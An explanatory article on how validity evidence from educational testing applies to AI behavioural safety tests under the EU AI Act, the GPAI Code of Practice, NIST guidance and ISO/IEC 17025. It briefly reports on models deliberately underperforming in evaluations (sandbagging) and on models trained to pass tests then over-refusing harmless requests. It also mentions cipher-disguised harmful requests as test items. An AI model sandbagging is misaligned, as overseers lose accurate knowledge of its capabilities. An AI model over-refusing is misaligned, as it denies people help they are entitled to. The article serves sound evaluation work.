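# Validity evidence for AI behavioural tests used in compliance

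## What a behavioural test is, and what the testing standards mean by validity

A behavioural test of an AI system gives the system a set of prompts or tasks, scores what it does with them, and turns the scores into a result. For a language model, which produces text in reply to text, the result is often an unsafe rate, which is the share of responses that a scorer marks as unsafe. Developers use such tests to compare one version of a model with the next, and misreading a result may lose them some weeks of work. A misreading is much more serious when the same result helps decide whether a system meets a legal or certification requirement, because an authority may then let a dangerous product onto the market or keep a harmless one off it.

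Schools, licensing boards and employers have used test scores to make decisions about people for over a century. Psychologists and educational researchers have worked out in some detail what evidence those decisions require, and they use the term "validity" for what the evidence has to establish.

### The parts of a test

In a small, invented safety test for a chat assistant, the items are 200 written requests for help with something harmful, twenty in each of ten hazard categories such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The conditions include a system prompt, which is a company's standing instruction placed before the user's words, and the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. The tester collects one response per item. The scorer is a second language model, called an LLM judge, which compares each response with a written rubric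 and marks it safe or unsafe. Aggregation divides the number of unsafe responses by 200 to give the unsafe rate. A model passes if this rate is below the pass mark of 5%.

Suppose the judge marks eight responses unsafe. The unsafe rate is 4% and the model passes.

The same model could get a different result if other parts of the test changed. If six of the responses that the judge marked safe open with a refusal but then give part of the help, a stricter rubric would count them as unsafe, and the model would fail with 14 in 200, or 7%. The tester might instead collect five responses per item and call an item unsafe if any of the five is. If every item carried the same 4% chance of an unsafe response on each try, the expected share of unsafe items would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If the same eight items went wrong every time and the other 192 never did, the share would stay at 4%. A tester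 who collects one response per item cannot tell these two cases apart, though a persistent user would quickly notice the difference. If all eight unsafe responses concern self-harm, they make up 40% of the 20 responses in that category, and a rule that applied the pass mark to each category would fail the model. A new system prompt or a higher temperature could also change the count, and nobody can work out by how much without running the test again.

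"This model has an unsafe rate of 4%" means that when the model answered these items under this system prompt and these settings, this judge, using this rubric, marked 4% of its responses unsafe. The result describes the whole procedure, not the model alone. The product that the public will use probably has a different system prompt, may have a filter, and will certainly have different users.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurement, evaluation and claims. Counting a language model's harmful outputs is measurement. Interpreting that count as a sign of how safe the model is in, for example, high-stakes medical advice is evaluation. The assertion that the model is ready for deployment is a claim, which the evaluation may or may not justify. The further a claim goes beyond what the tester measured, the more evidence it needs. In the paper's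 example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The paper adds that a test may support a narrow claim even if it cannot support a broad one.

### What the result decides

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider or an independent body establishes that a product or system meets specified requirements. In self-assessment, the provider runs the checks, keeps the records and declares conformity on its own responsibility. In third-party assessment, an independent body does the checking, or reviews the provider's, and may then issue a certificate that buyers and authorities rely on without repeating the work. Laws and certification schemes differ in which route they prescribe. Either route ends in a pass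 or a fail, and either result can be wrong. A wrong pass exposes users to a harmful system, and the assurance may make those users less careful. A wrong fail delays a useful product, forces the developer to do another round of training, and gives every developer a reason to make models over-refuse, meaning that they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the tester needs a better measurement to reduce both.

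### The Standards

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (the Standards) are the most developed statement of what such a measurement needs. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published them jointly with two other American bodies since 1966, according to its *Testing Standards*. Its partners are the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The first joint edition replaced two documents from the 1950s, and the three American bodies list further editions in 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. The 2014 edition has been free to read since March 2021, and their *Open Access files* also include the 1999 edition. The Standards are not law, but American courts have accepted them as an authoritative source on good testing practice.

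NCME describes one of the problems behind the 2014 revision as a tension between proprietary algorithms, such as those that score essays automatically, and test users' need to evaluate what those algorithms do. An assessor faces the same problem when safety scores come from an LLM judge whose owner will not disclose how it works.

AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who will write a new edition, and the committee has since presented proposed changes to members of the sponsoring bodies. NCME's *President's Message* (June 2026) described the revision as "on track for public comment in early fall". Public comment comes before publication, and no new edition was out by December 2026, so the 2014 edition remains the one to use. *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* reports that the members who responded wanted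 the revision to address AI, machine learning and automation.

In the Standards, the test taker is a person. The reasoning about evidence applies well to models, but the techniques apply less well because many of them assume hundreds of separate test takers, and a compliance test may have only one.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The 2014 edition of the Standards defines validity as the extent to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". Evidence can therefore support or undermine a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, but it cannot validate the test itself. The Standards call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Some theorists would prefer to settle what a score means before asking whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends treating interpretation and use as one idea,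 because the context of use already shapes the design of the test and should also shape the research on it.

The Standards illustrate this with a mathematics test. A school might use it to place a pupil in a course, a state to endorse a diploma, and a college to admit applicants, and each use assumes something different about what a high score means. Likewise, evidence about the invented safety test can be enough for a developer but not for a certifier. A developer who compares two drafts of a model needs the test to rank them correctly. If the judge misses a third of all unsafe responses in both drafts, the ranking will usually still be correct. A certifier who compares the 4% with a pass mark of 5% also needs the rate itself to be accurate. If the judge found eight unsafe responses but missed a third of the total, the model gave about twelve, which is 6% and above the pass mark.

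The Standards also make a test's developer responsible for providing evidence for the uses the developer intends, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose responsible for supporting that use. A company or an authority that turns a research benchmark into a pass-or-fail requirement is therefore responsible for evidence that the benchmark's creators may never have collected.

Validation starts from a written statement of the interpretation, out of which the validator draws the propositions that must hold if it is to stand. (Michael Kane's argument-based method is the best-known way of doing this.) For the invented test they would run roughly as follows:

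- the 200 items represent the harmful requests that the requirement covers;
- the judge marks as unsafe what competent people would mark as unsafe;
- another 200 items, or another run, would give nearly the same rate;
- the model's low rate comes from a tendency to refuse harmful requests and from nothing else;
- the model would behave in use as it does in the test;
- 5% is a defensible place for the pass mark.

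Strong support for one of these does not strengthen the others. For example, perfect agreement between a judge and human experts does not help if the test items leave out half of what the law covers.

### How an interpretation goes wrong

The construct is the attribute that a tester means to measure, which in the example is the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. The Standards describe an anxiety test that records only bodily reactions and misses thoughts and feelings. A safety test of single questions in English has the same defect if the construct includes refusing in long conversations and in other languages. A model could pass that test and still comply with any user who makes a harmful request a fourth time.

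Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary because of something other than the construct. Scores on a reading test, for example, may depend on how familiar a child is with the subject of the passage. Suppose a safety test includes some requests written in a simple cipher, to check whether the model complies with harmful requests when they are disguised. A weak model that cannot read the cipher produces harmless nonsense, which the judge marks as safe. A stronger model reads the requests and sometimes complies, so the weak model gets a better safety score because it is less capable. The example also shows why it is hard to fix both this fault and construct underrepresentation. The tester added the cipher requests to widen coverage, but they also made scores depend on decoding skill.

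Reliability is how far scores stay the same when somebody repeats the measurement with other items, runs, scorers or conditions. No interpretation of the scores holds without it, because a rate that varies between 2% and 9% from run to run cannot show that a model is below 5%. But consistent scores can still be wrong. A scorer that marks every response safe if it contains the word "sorry" will always give identical marks to identical responses, and it will be wrong about every response that apologises and then explains how to pick the lock. *Validity in Psychological Tests*, an online textbook chapter, cites a review of published research which found that researchers often claimed construct validity on the basis of reliability alone. The same shortcut is tempting for AI tests, because rerunning a model costs so little.

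### Five sources of evidence

The Standards group validity evidence into five sources that all contribute to one judgement. They do not require evidence from all five in every case, but they do require adequate support for each proposition on which the interpretation depends. *Validity in Psychological Tests* describes the aim as a coherent argument rather than one result from each category.

Evidence from test content concerns how well the items match the construct. The Standards give an example close to the compliance case. The developer of a licensing test sets out the parts of an occupation that matter to the reason for regulating it, and experts then sort the items into those parts and judge whether the set is representative. For a language model, specialists in each hazard could sort the 200 requests without seeing the test's own labels. If they assign no requests to "advice to a minor",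 and the requirement covers minors, the gap is clear before anyone runs the model. Agreement statistics help to organise these judgements but cannot replace the reasoning that ties an item to the construct.

A second source of validity evidence is how the test taker arrives at a response. Researchers who test people often interview them about their answers. *Validity in Psychological Tests* describes interviews with fifth-grade pupils, still learning English, who knew the science but got items wrong because the wording led them to answer a different question. It also reports on a questionnaire item about compassion that went through six versions before 19 of 20 respondents understood it as intended. Interviewing a model is less useful, because its explanation of a refusal may not reflect what produced the refusal. The tester can instead change the item and compare the responses. If a model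 declines to help poison a neighbour's dog and also declines to say which houseplants are poisonous to dogs, it may be reacting to the mention of poison rather than to the intent to harm. Evidence about the response process also covers how scorers reach their marks. An LLM judge that rates longer responses as safer regardless of their content is not applying its rubric.

Internal structure means the pattern of relations among a test's items. A single unsafe rate over ten hazard categories implies that the categories belong together, so models that do badly on fraud should tend to do badly on weapons. If twenty models rank quite differently from one category to the next, the overall rate averages unlike things, and the tester should report a separate rate for each category. Psychologists examine such patterns with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions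 behind many correlated answers. They usually have many respondents who are more or less independent. There are few language models by comparison, and many were built from the same base model or trained on the same text, so a clear structure in their scores is weaker evidence than it would be in people's scores.

Scores should also relate to other measures and outcomes as theory predicts. The unsafe rate should agree fairly closely with a different, credible test of the same tendency (convergent evidence) and much less with a measure of something distinct, such as arithmetic skill (discriminant evidence). Criterion evidence relates the scores to an outcome observed outside the test. For a chat assistant, that could be the share of unsafe responses that human reviewers find in a sample of real conversations from the three months after release. *Validity in Psychological Tests* advises researchers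 to set the expected direction and size of these relations from theory before looking at the correlations. With only a few models and a dozen possible comparisons, some correlation will nearly always look encouraging.

The last source of evidence is the consequences of testing, both the intended benefits and the side effects. Suppose providers learn that certification depends on the 200 requests and train their models until all of them pass, and the models begin to turn away nurses who ask about maximum doses. The unsafe rate would then fall partly because the test no longer measures what it did. Theorists have long disputed whether such effects bear on validity itself or only on whether a valid test is worth using.

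### From Cronbach and Meehl to Messick, and a dissent

For part of the twentieth century, testers judged a test by how well it predicted outcomes, and why it predicted them hardly mattered. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that testers who read scores as a measure of an attribute that no single observation defines must set out a theory of how that attribute relates to others and check the scores against it. An IQ score may predict success in graduate school even if no one knows what it measures, but calling it a measure of intelligence requires such a theory and check. Over the following decades, Samuel Messick combined content, prediction and construct into one overall judgement about the inferences and actions that people base on scores, and the 1999 and 2014 Standards largely follow his account. Writers on AI evaluation often still divide validity into types. Salaudeen and colleagues,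 for example, distinguish content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity and decline to put them all under one heading. The two literatures therefore use different names for much the same evidence.

The Standards' view of validity is not universal. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much simpler one, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, and no number of correlations can constitute it. The causal requirement is easier to check for language models than for people, because an experimenter can train a copy of a model to be more willing to help with harm and see whether its unsafe rate rises. The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. A model that always refuses to discuss explosives but readily drafts phishing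 emails may have no general tendency to refuse harmful requests, in which case a single unsafe rate summarises its answers but does not measure a single attribute.

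## What current law and official guidance ask of a test

Under the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a company that provides a high-risk AI system must put it through conformity assessment before selling it. A company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk, in practice one of the most capable models on the market, must evaluate the model, but the Act does not require a conformity assessment, and the evaluation does not lead to a certificate.

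The same language model can fall under both sets of rules. Suppose a developer evaluates its new model for systemic risk, and another company builds that model into software for sorting job applications. The software is a high-risk system, so the second company must assess it as a whole. That company cannot rely on the developer's results alone, because evidence that the model refuses to help with weapons does not show that the software ranks applicants well.

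### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses of AI. The first three fall under Annex III of the Act, which covers stand-alone systems in eight areas. Robot-assisted surgery is an example of AI in a product that other EU safety law already regulates.

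The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed the rules for Annex III systems and for AI in regulated products. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

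Article 43 determines who assesses a system. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education and credit, providers use internal control, examining their own quality management system and technical documentation. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications in full, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product. Any substantial modification of a system requires a new assessment, so a provider who changes the underlying language model may also have to show that the old test still suits the new system.

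Under *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It may require further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Internal control has no such outside review, so for a CV sorter, the company that designed the test also decides whether the evidence behind it is good enough. The first outsider to read that evidence may be an authority investigating a complaint. The European Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm.

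Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the test data and procedures, include signed and dated test reports, and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system.

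The explanation required by Annex IV comes closest to a validity argument in these rules, but a weak explanation could pass as adequate. For example, the provider of a CV sorter might report that its software agrees with the correct ranking 95% of the time, and call this metric appropriate because the software's job is to rank. If the "correct" ranking came from recruiters' past decisions, the 95% means that the software reproduces those decisions, along with any prejudice in them. The provider would still need evidence that the recruiters had picked the people who could do the job. The Act also makes the provider set the threshold in advance, which stops anyone from changing it after seeing the result, but the threshold can still be far too lenient.

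### Harmonised standards

Technical standards should eventually make words such as "appropriate" more precise. Three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request links this presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which include the provisions on testing and accuracy. A standard could therefore determine for years what evidence a test needs.

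The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that they had published it by the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had published its reference. A quality management system governs how an organisation works, including who writes the test procedures, who approves them and how staff keep records. A company could follow the whole standard and still run a test that measures the wrong thing.

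Test methods fall mainly under the standards on accuracy and robustness, which were still in development in late 2026. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, so this work will not produce test methods for general-purpose models. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, has looked into the drafting process, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she called for more openness.

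The contents of the accuracy standard will matter most in biometrics. While it is missing, a provider of a biometric system cannot apply a complete set of harmonised standards and must use a notified body, unless common specifications fill the gap. Once the set is complete, the provider can follow it and assess itself. If the standard accepts poor evidence about test methods, biometric providers will then be able to rely on that evidence without needing an outside examiner.

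### Evaluation of general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers may use the code to demonstrate compliance, though adherence is not conclusive proof. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only.

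*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

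An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as science allows within the evaluation setting and no flaw in the method undermines them. The drafters list many ways to show this. Some are statistical, such as using a large enough sample and reporting statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference. Others address confounding, which is much the same problem as construct-irrelevant variance. For example, evaluators can keep test items out of the training data or rerun the evaluation with different prompts and safeguards. They can also read the model's outputs closely, hide from human annotators which model they are marking, or report how often the annotators agree.

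External validity means that the evaluation is calibrated well enough for its results to indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is. Reproducibility means that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. Evaluators could show this by having an independent party successfully repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the data, code and methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

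These are all examples, and signatories can choose among them. The choice matters most for external validity, where the examples are descriptions. The tester of the invented chat assistant could write that the test used single questions in English, while the product has a filter and holds long conversations in twenty languages. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the 4% unsafe rate would be 1% or 15% in the product.

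The terms come from the methodology of experiments. In 1957 Donald Campbell distinguished internal validity, which concerns whether a treatment caused an effect in an experiment, from external validity, which concerns whether it would do so elsewhere. In 1979 he and Thomas Cook added two more kinds, statistical conclusion validity and construct validity. The code's definitions cover the statistical kind under internal validity but have no counterpart to construct validity. Readers can see this gap by comparing the definitions and Appendix 3, which sets out how signatories must evaluate models, with the evidence that the Standards call for.

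| Evidence in the Standards | Counterpart in the code's definitions and Appendix 3 |
|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | None required |
| Test content | Varied test environments; evaluators who know the risk |
| Response process | Close reading of outputs; legible reasoning traces; checks on annotators |
| Internal structure | None |
| Relations with other measures and outcomes | Description of how the test differs from real use; no comparison with outcomes required |
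| Consequences of testing | None |
| Reliability | Repeated runs under varied conditions; independent reproduction |
| Justified pass mark | None for test scores |

The missing definition causes the most trouble, because nobody can judge whether a result is accurate without knowing what the test is meant to measure. A test of harmful manipulation might measure how often a model's messages change people's minds, how often the model makes false claims to persuade them, or how readily it writes propaganda on request. All three versions could have large samples, good controls and reproducible results, yet rank the same models differently. Neither the definitions nor Appendix 3 requires the evaluator to write down what the test measures, although signatories must develop scenarios in which each risk could materialise, and a careful evaluator can work out a definition from a scenario.

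The chapter comes closer to requiring a justified pass mark. Each signatory must describe and justify the criteria by which it accepts or rejects a systemic risk. But these criteria concern the risk as a whole, so someone still has to argue from a score to a level of risk. The chapter also allows a direct comparison of scores. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A low score is the safe result here because it suggests less capability to do harm. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation.

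In that comparison, the older model's score serves as a pass mark. The drafters require a safety margin for measurement error, but a margin for random variation in scores does not help if the benchmarks leave out the capability that has grown. If both models get 98% on an easy chemistry test, the new one may still be much better at the steps that a weapons maker finds difficult. The signatory must also have no reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen, which gives some protection, but only if the signatory looks beyond the benchmarks.

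Appendix 3 sets stricter requirements for how testers get a model to show what it can do. Signatories must use techniques that reduce the chance of missing a capability, including the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, which evaluators call sandbagging. Their testing must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools the model will have in use. The invented test, with one plain request per item, estimates how often the assistant gives unsafe help to someone who simply asks. It does not measure how much help a determined group of experts could extract, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

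The chapter gives almost no attention to the consequences of testing. One recital encourages providers to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, so the drafters considered one side effect. But that recital is about safeguards, and signatories have no duty to check whether testing has made their models refuse requests they should answer.

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* in 2025 for providers and evaluators who face these requirements. It collects practices for benchmarks and for human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. It is organised around the same three ideas of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so it is useful for carrying out the code's requirements. Evaluators will still need the Standards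 to argue for a particular interpretation of the scores.

### The new ban on sexual imagery

A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 also depends on how a system behaves. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not put in place reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get round them.

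A provider can hardly demonstrate this without a behavioural test, yet the recitals do not specify an acceptable rate, number of attempts or scoring method. One tester might call an output reproducible if it appears once in three tries, another if it appears once in a thousand. The test items are also unusually hard to write and score, since a successful attack may produce material that is illegal to possess. The recitals allow red-teaming and evaluation to check compliance, but only where national law provides a defence for it.

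### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the initial public draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary advice on defining an evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility are only beginning to emerge. Another document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical models for evaluation.

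International guidance still cited the draft in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers readers to NIST's draft for more detail on setting objectives and uses it as a guide for designing test procedures. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests.

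The Network treats construct validity much more directly than the EU code does. An evaluator should first decide why the evaluation is necessary, then define precisely what it will measure, what it leaves out and whether the construct has parts that need separate measurement. Next, the evaluator should explain how the tasks and metrics fit this definition, compare the test with existing tests of similar things and discuss its limitations. Before using a public benchmark, the evaluator should inspect its items by hand where possible, and record whether it measures the construct directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts some later outcome. The three cases need different evidence. For example, the evaluator should check how well the items of a directly relevant benchmark cover the range of tasks, while a benchmark related in theory needs support from threat models and subject experts.

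This covers a good deal of what the Standards require under test content, and part of what they require under relations with other measures. The Network also advises evaluators to check an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that automation can change what a test measures, because evaluators tend to shift towards constructs that a machine can easily score. For example, counting refusals is easy to automate, but deciding whether a long answer would help a poisoner takes an expert, so a safety tester with a small budget may count refusals and report the result as a measure of safety.

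But the Network's guidance does not cover most tests of whether a model behaves safely. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of safeguards, including automated ones such as refusal tests. It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret results. The invented test of 200 harmful requests therefore falls outside the guidance, because it is a refusal test, built from scratch, whose result has to be interpreted as a pass or a fail. Its tester can still use the guidance's steps for defining a construct, which do not depend on measuring capability, but the guidance does not cover how to interpret a 4% unsafe rate.

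### ISO/IEC 17025 and the validation of test methods

Laboratories that test water, steel or electrical goods have a long-established rule for validating their own methods in ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies use the standard to decide which laboratories to recognise. Under the 2017 edition, a laboratory must validate any non-standard method, any method it designed itself, and any standard method it has modified or uses outside its intended scope. The validation must be as extensive as the application requires. The AI Act does not require providers to hold accreditation under this standard for their own tests.

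ISO/IEC 17025 lists several techniques for validating a method. A laboratory can measure reference materials with known properties, vary the test conditions to see whether the result changes, compare its results with those of another validated method or another laboratory, and work out the measurement uncertainty. It must keep a record of the requirements, procedure and results, with a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore ties validity to a use, as the Standards do.

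Most of these techniques have a workable equivalent for language models. Responses that experts have already marked can serve as reference material for an LLM judge, and a model deliberately trained to give unsafe answers can serve as reference material for the whole test. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that changes a validated method must determine the effect of the change and revalidate the method if the change affects the original validation. This rule is especially useful because a company that supplies an LLM judge over the internet may update it with little notice. A tester following the standard would have to treat the update as a possible change of method, even if the items and rubric stayed the same.

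The standard assumes agreement on what is being measured, as there is when a chemist measures lead in drinking water. There is no such agreement on what a safety test should measure. If ten laboratories ran the same 200 requests and got the same unsafe rate, that would be good evidence that the test is reliable but weak evidence that it measures safety.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to document a decision rule, which states how it takes measurement uncertainty into account, and to consider the risk that the rule will lead to a false acceptance or a false rejection. For the invented assistant, with an unsafe rate of 4% and a pass mark of 5%, the tester would have to say before issuing a pass whether a measured rate just under the mark is enough, or whether it must be below the mark by some margin.

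## State the claim, define the behaviour and choose the test items

Whoever builds a safety test has to write down what it should measure first, because neither the AI Act nor the code of practice specifies this. Suppose an online electronics shop in Britain wants a certificate for its chatbot and proposes the claim "this customer-service assistant does not help users commit fraud". Two competent testers could read that claim and write tests that share hardly any items. One might ask the assistant for phishing emails, while the other might pose as a customer who wants a refund for a laptop he has kept.

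### A claim that a test can support

The shop can prevent this by replacing each loose word with a decision:

- "This customer-service assistant" is version 3.2 of the shop's system, which combines a particular language model, system prompt and output filter with tools that look up orders and issue refunds of up to £50.
- "Users" are customers in the UK who type in English or Polish.
- "Fraud" means false refund claims, card fraud, takeover of another customer's account, impersonation of the shop, and the forwarding of goods bought with stolen cards.
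- "Help" means that the assistant writes text, gives advice, discloses data or takes an action that would make the deception easier, after the customer's messages have revealed it.
- "Does not" means that the assistant helps in less than an agreed share of such conversations, since no number of tests could show that it never helps.

The permitted conclusion is then that version 3.2 helps with these five kinds of fraud in less than the agreed share of English or Polish conversations in which a customer reveals a fraudulent purpose. A new language model or a higher refund limit would make it a different system, so the certificate would no longer apply.

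The definition of help is the most debatable of these decisions. If a customer gets a refund by lying about a lost parcel, and the assistant had no sign of fraud, then under this definition the assistant has not helped. But the shop still loses the money, and a certifier might object that most people would expect the claim to cover such cases. The shop could widen the definition or reword the claim. Either way, the disagreement comes up before anyone has run the test, when it is easy to settle.

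"The assistant is safe" is a much broader claim, which this test cannot support however many fraud items the shop adds. The assistant could refuse them all and still tell a customer to keep charging a swollen battery, or respond badly to a message about suicide. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about directly observable things from claims about abstract ones. How often the assistant helps with fraud is observable. A tester who measures it directly mainly has to show that the items cover the relevant cases and that the result holds outside the test. Safety is abstract, so the shop would first have to say what safety consists of, then test each part and justify how it combines the results.

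### Kane's argument from response to decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, responded to a practical problem with the 1985 Standards, which told testers that more sources of evidence were better than fewer but gave little advice on which to choose. A tester with a small budget would naturally collect whatever was easiest. Kane compared this to a pilot making excellent time without knowing where he is heading.

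His solution was to write down the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision, and then to look for evidence on the assumptions most likely to be wrong. Kane called the written reasoning the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument. The first is now usually called the interpretation/use argument, the name that Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gave it. It typically has four inferences. For the shop they could look like this:

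| Inference | What must be true | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From response to score | The LLM judge marks a response unsafe when it gives help as defined | Fraud investigators mark a sample of the same responses | Investigators find usable help in responses that the judge marked safe |
| From score to all possible items | Another set of items from the same domain would give nearly the same rate | A sampling plan; results from a second set of items | A second set, written to the same plan, gives a much higher rate |
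| From the test to behaviour in use | The assistant treats real customers as it treats the test items | Reviewers look for help with fraud in a sample of real conversations | The rate in real conversations is well above the rate in the test |
| From behaviour to decision | A rate this low justifies a certificate | Losses from each kind of fraud; reasons for the pass mark | Losses are unacceptable even at the permitted rate, or the assistant turns honest customers away |

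The last column is useful only if the shop fills it in with numbers before running the test. For example, the shop might replace "much higher" with "more than two percentage points higher". Otherwise the shop can look at almost any result and decide that the difference is small.

Kane warned that the most troublesome assumptions are the unstated ones. His example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra and that the test measures it. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course works. If the course teaches students nothing, placing them in it does them no good, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

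The shop also assumes, without stating it, that a refusal prevents fraud. A customer who wants a template for a false damage report can probably find one on the web in a minute, so refusing may prevent very little. Another person's order history, however, is available only from the shop. The two failures would count equally in a simple unsafe rate, though the second does far more harm.

*The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) shows how to write out each inference using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose the assistant answers a request for a false damage report with "I can't help with that". This reply is the datum, and the claim is that it is safe. The warrant, which connects the two, is that the judge marks replies as an investigator would. A rebuttal describes when the warrant would fail, for example if a ready-made report follows the refusal.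 The claim then becomes the datum for the next inference, in which the shop includes the "safe" mark in a rate and generalises from that rate to other fraud requests.

Kane offered the four inferences as examples, not as a checklist. Developers of language tests usually add another at the start, from the domain to the tasks, and check whether the tasks represent the activities that matter and cover them well. Testers of language models should do the same, because it is easy to download a set of prompts and work out afterwards what they measure. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) lists choosing a test as the fourth of eight validation steps, after defining the construct, the decision and the argument.

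Cook and Hatala also give a medical example of how the last inference can fail. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

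An argument of this kind can also justify a test for only some uses. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* examines the four inferences for a checklist that rates how trainees set up a surgical robot. It finds support for the scoring and for agreement between raters, and partial support for extending the results to real operations. It concludes that the checklist is good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

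### Four levels between an idea and a number

A novelist's question about con artists, a lesson in spotting phishing and a forged invoice all relate to helping people commit fraud. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call such a broad range of meanings the background concept, the first of four levels in a framework they adapt from the social sciences. The second level, the systematised concept, is an explicit definition that says which observable things count. The third is the measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

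The main example is text that demeans social groups. The testers choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then choose observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease, and define an output's score as the number of times these signs occur. They make all these choices before deciding who will count the signs, writing guidelines and training the annotators.

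The shop's definition of help gives four signs, each either present or absent in a conversation: the assistant drafts deceptive text, explains how to get past a check, discloses another customer's data, or takes an action such as changing a delivery address. A conversation with any of these signs is unsafe. The four signs and this rule make up the systematised concept. The LLM judge's rubric, the choice of judge and the formula for the unsafe rate belong to the third level.

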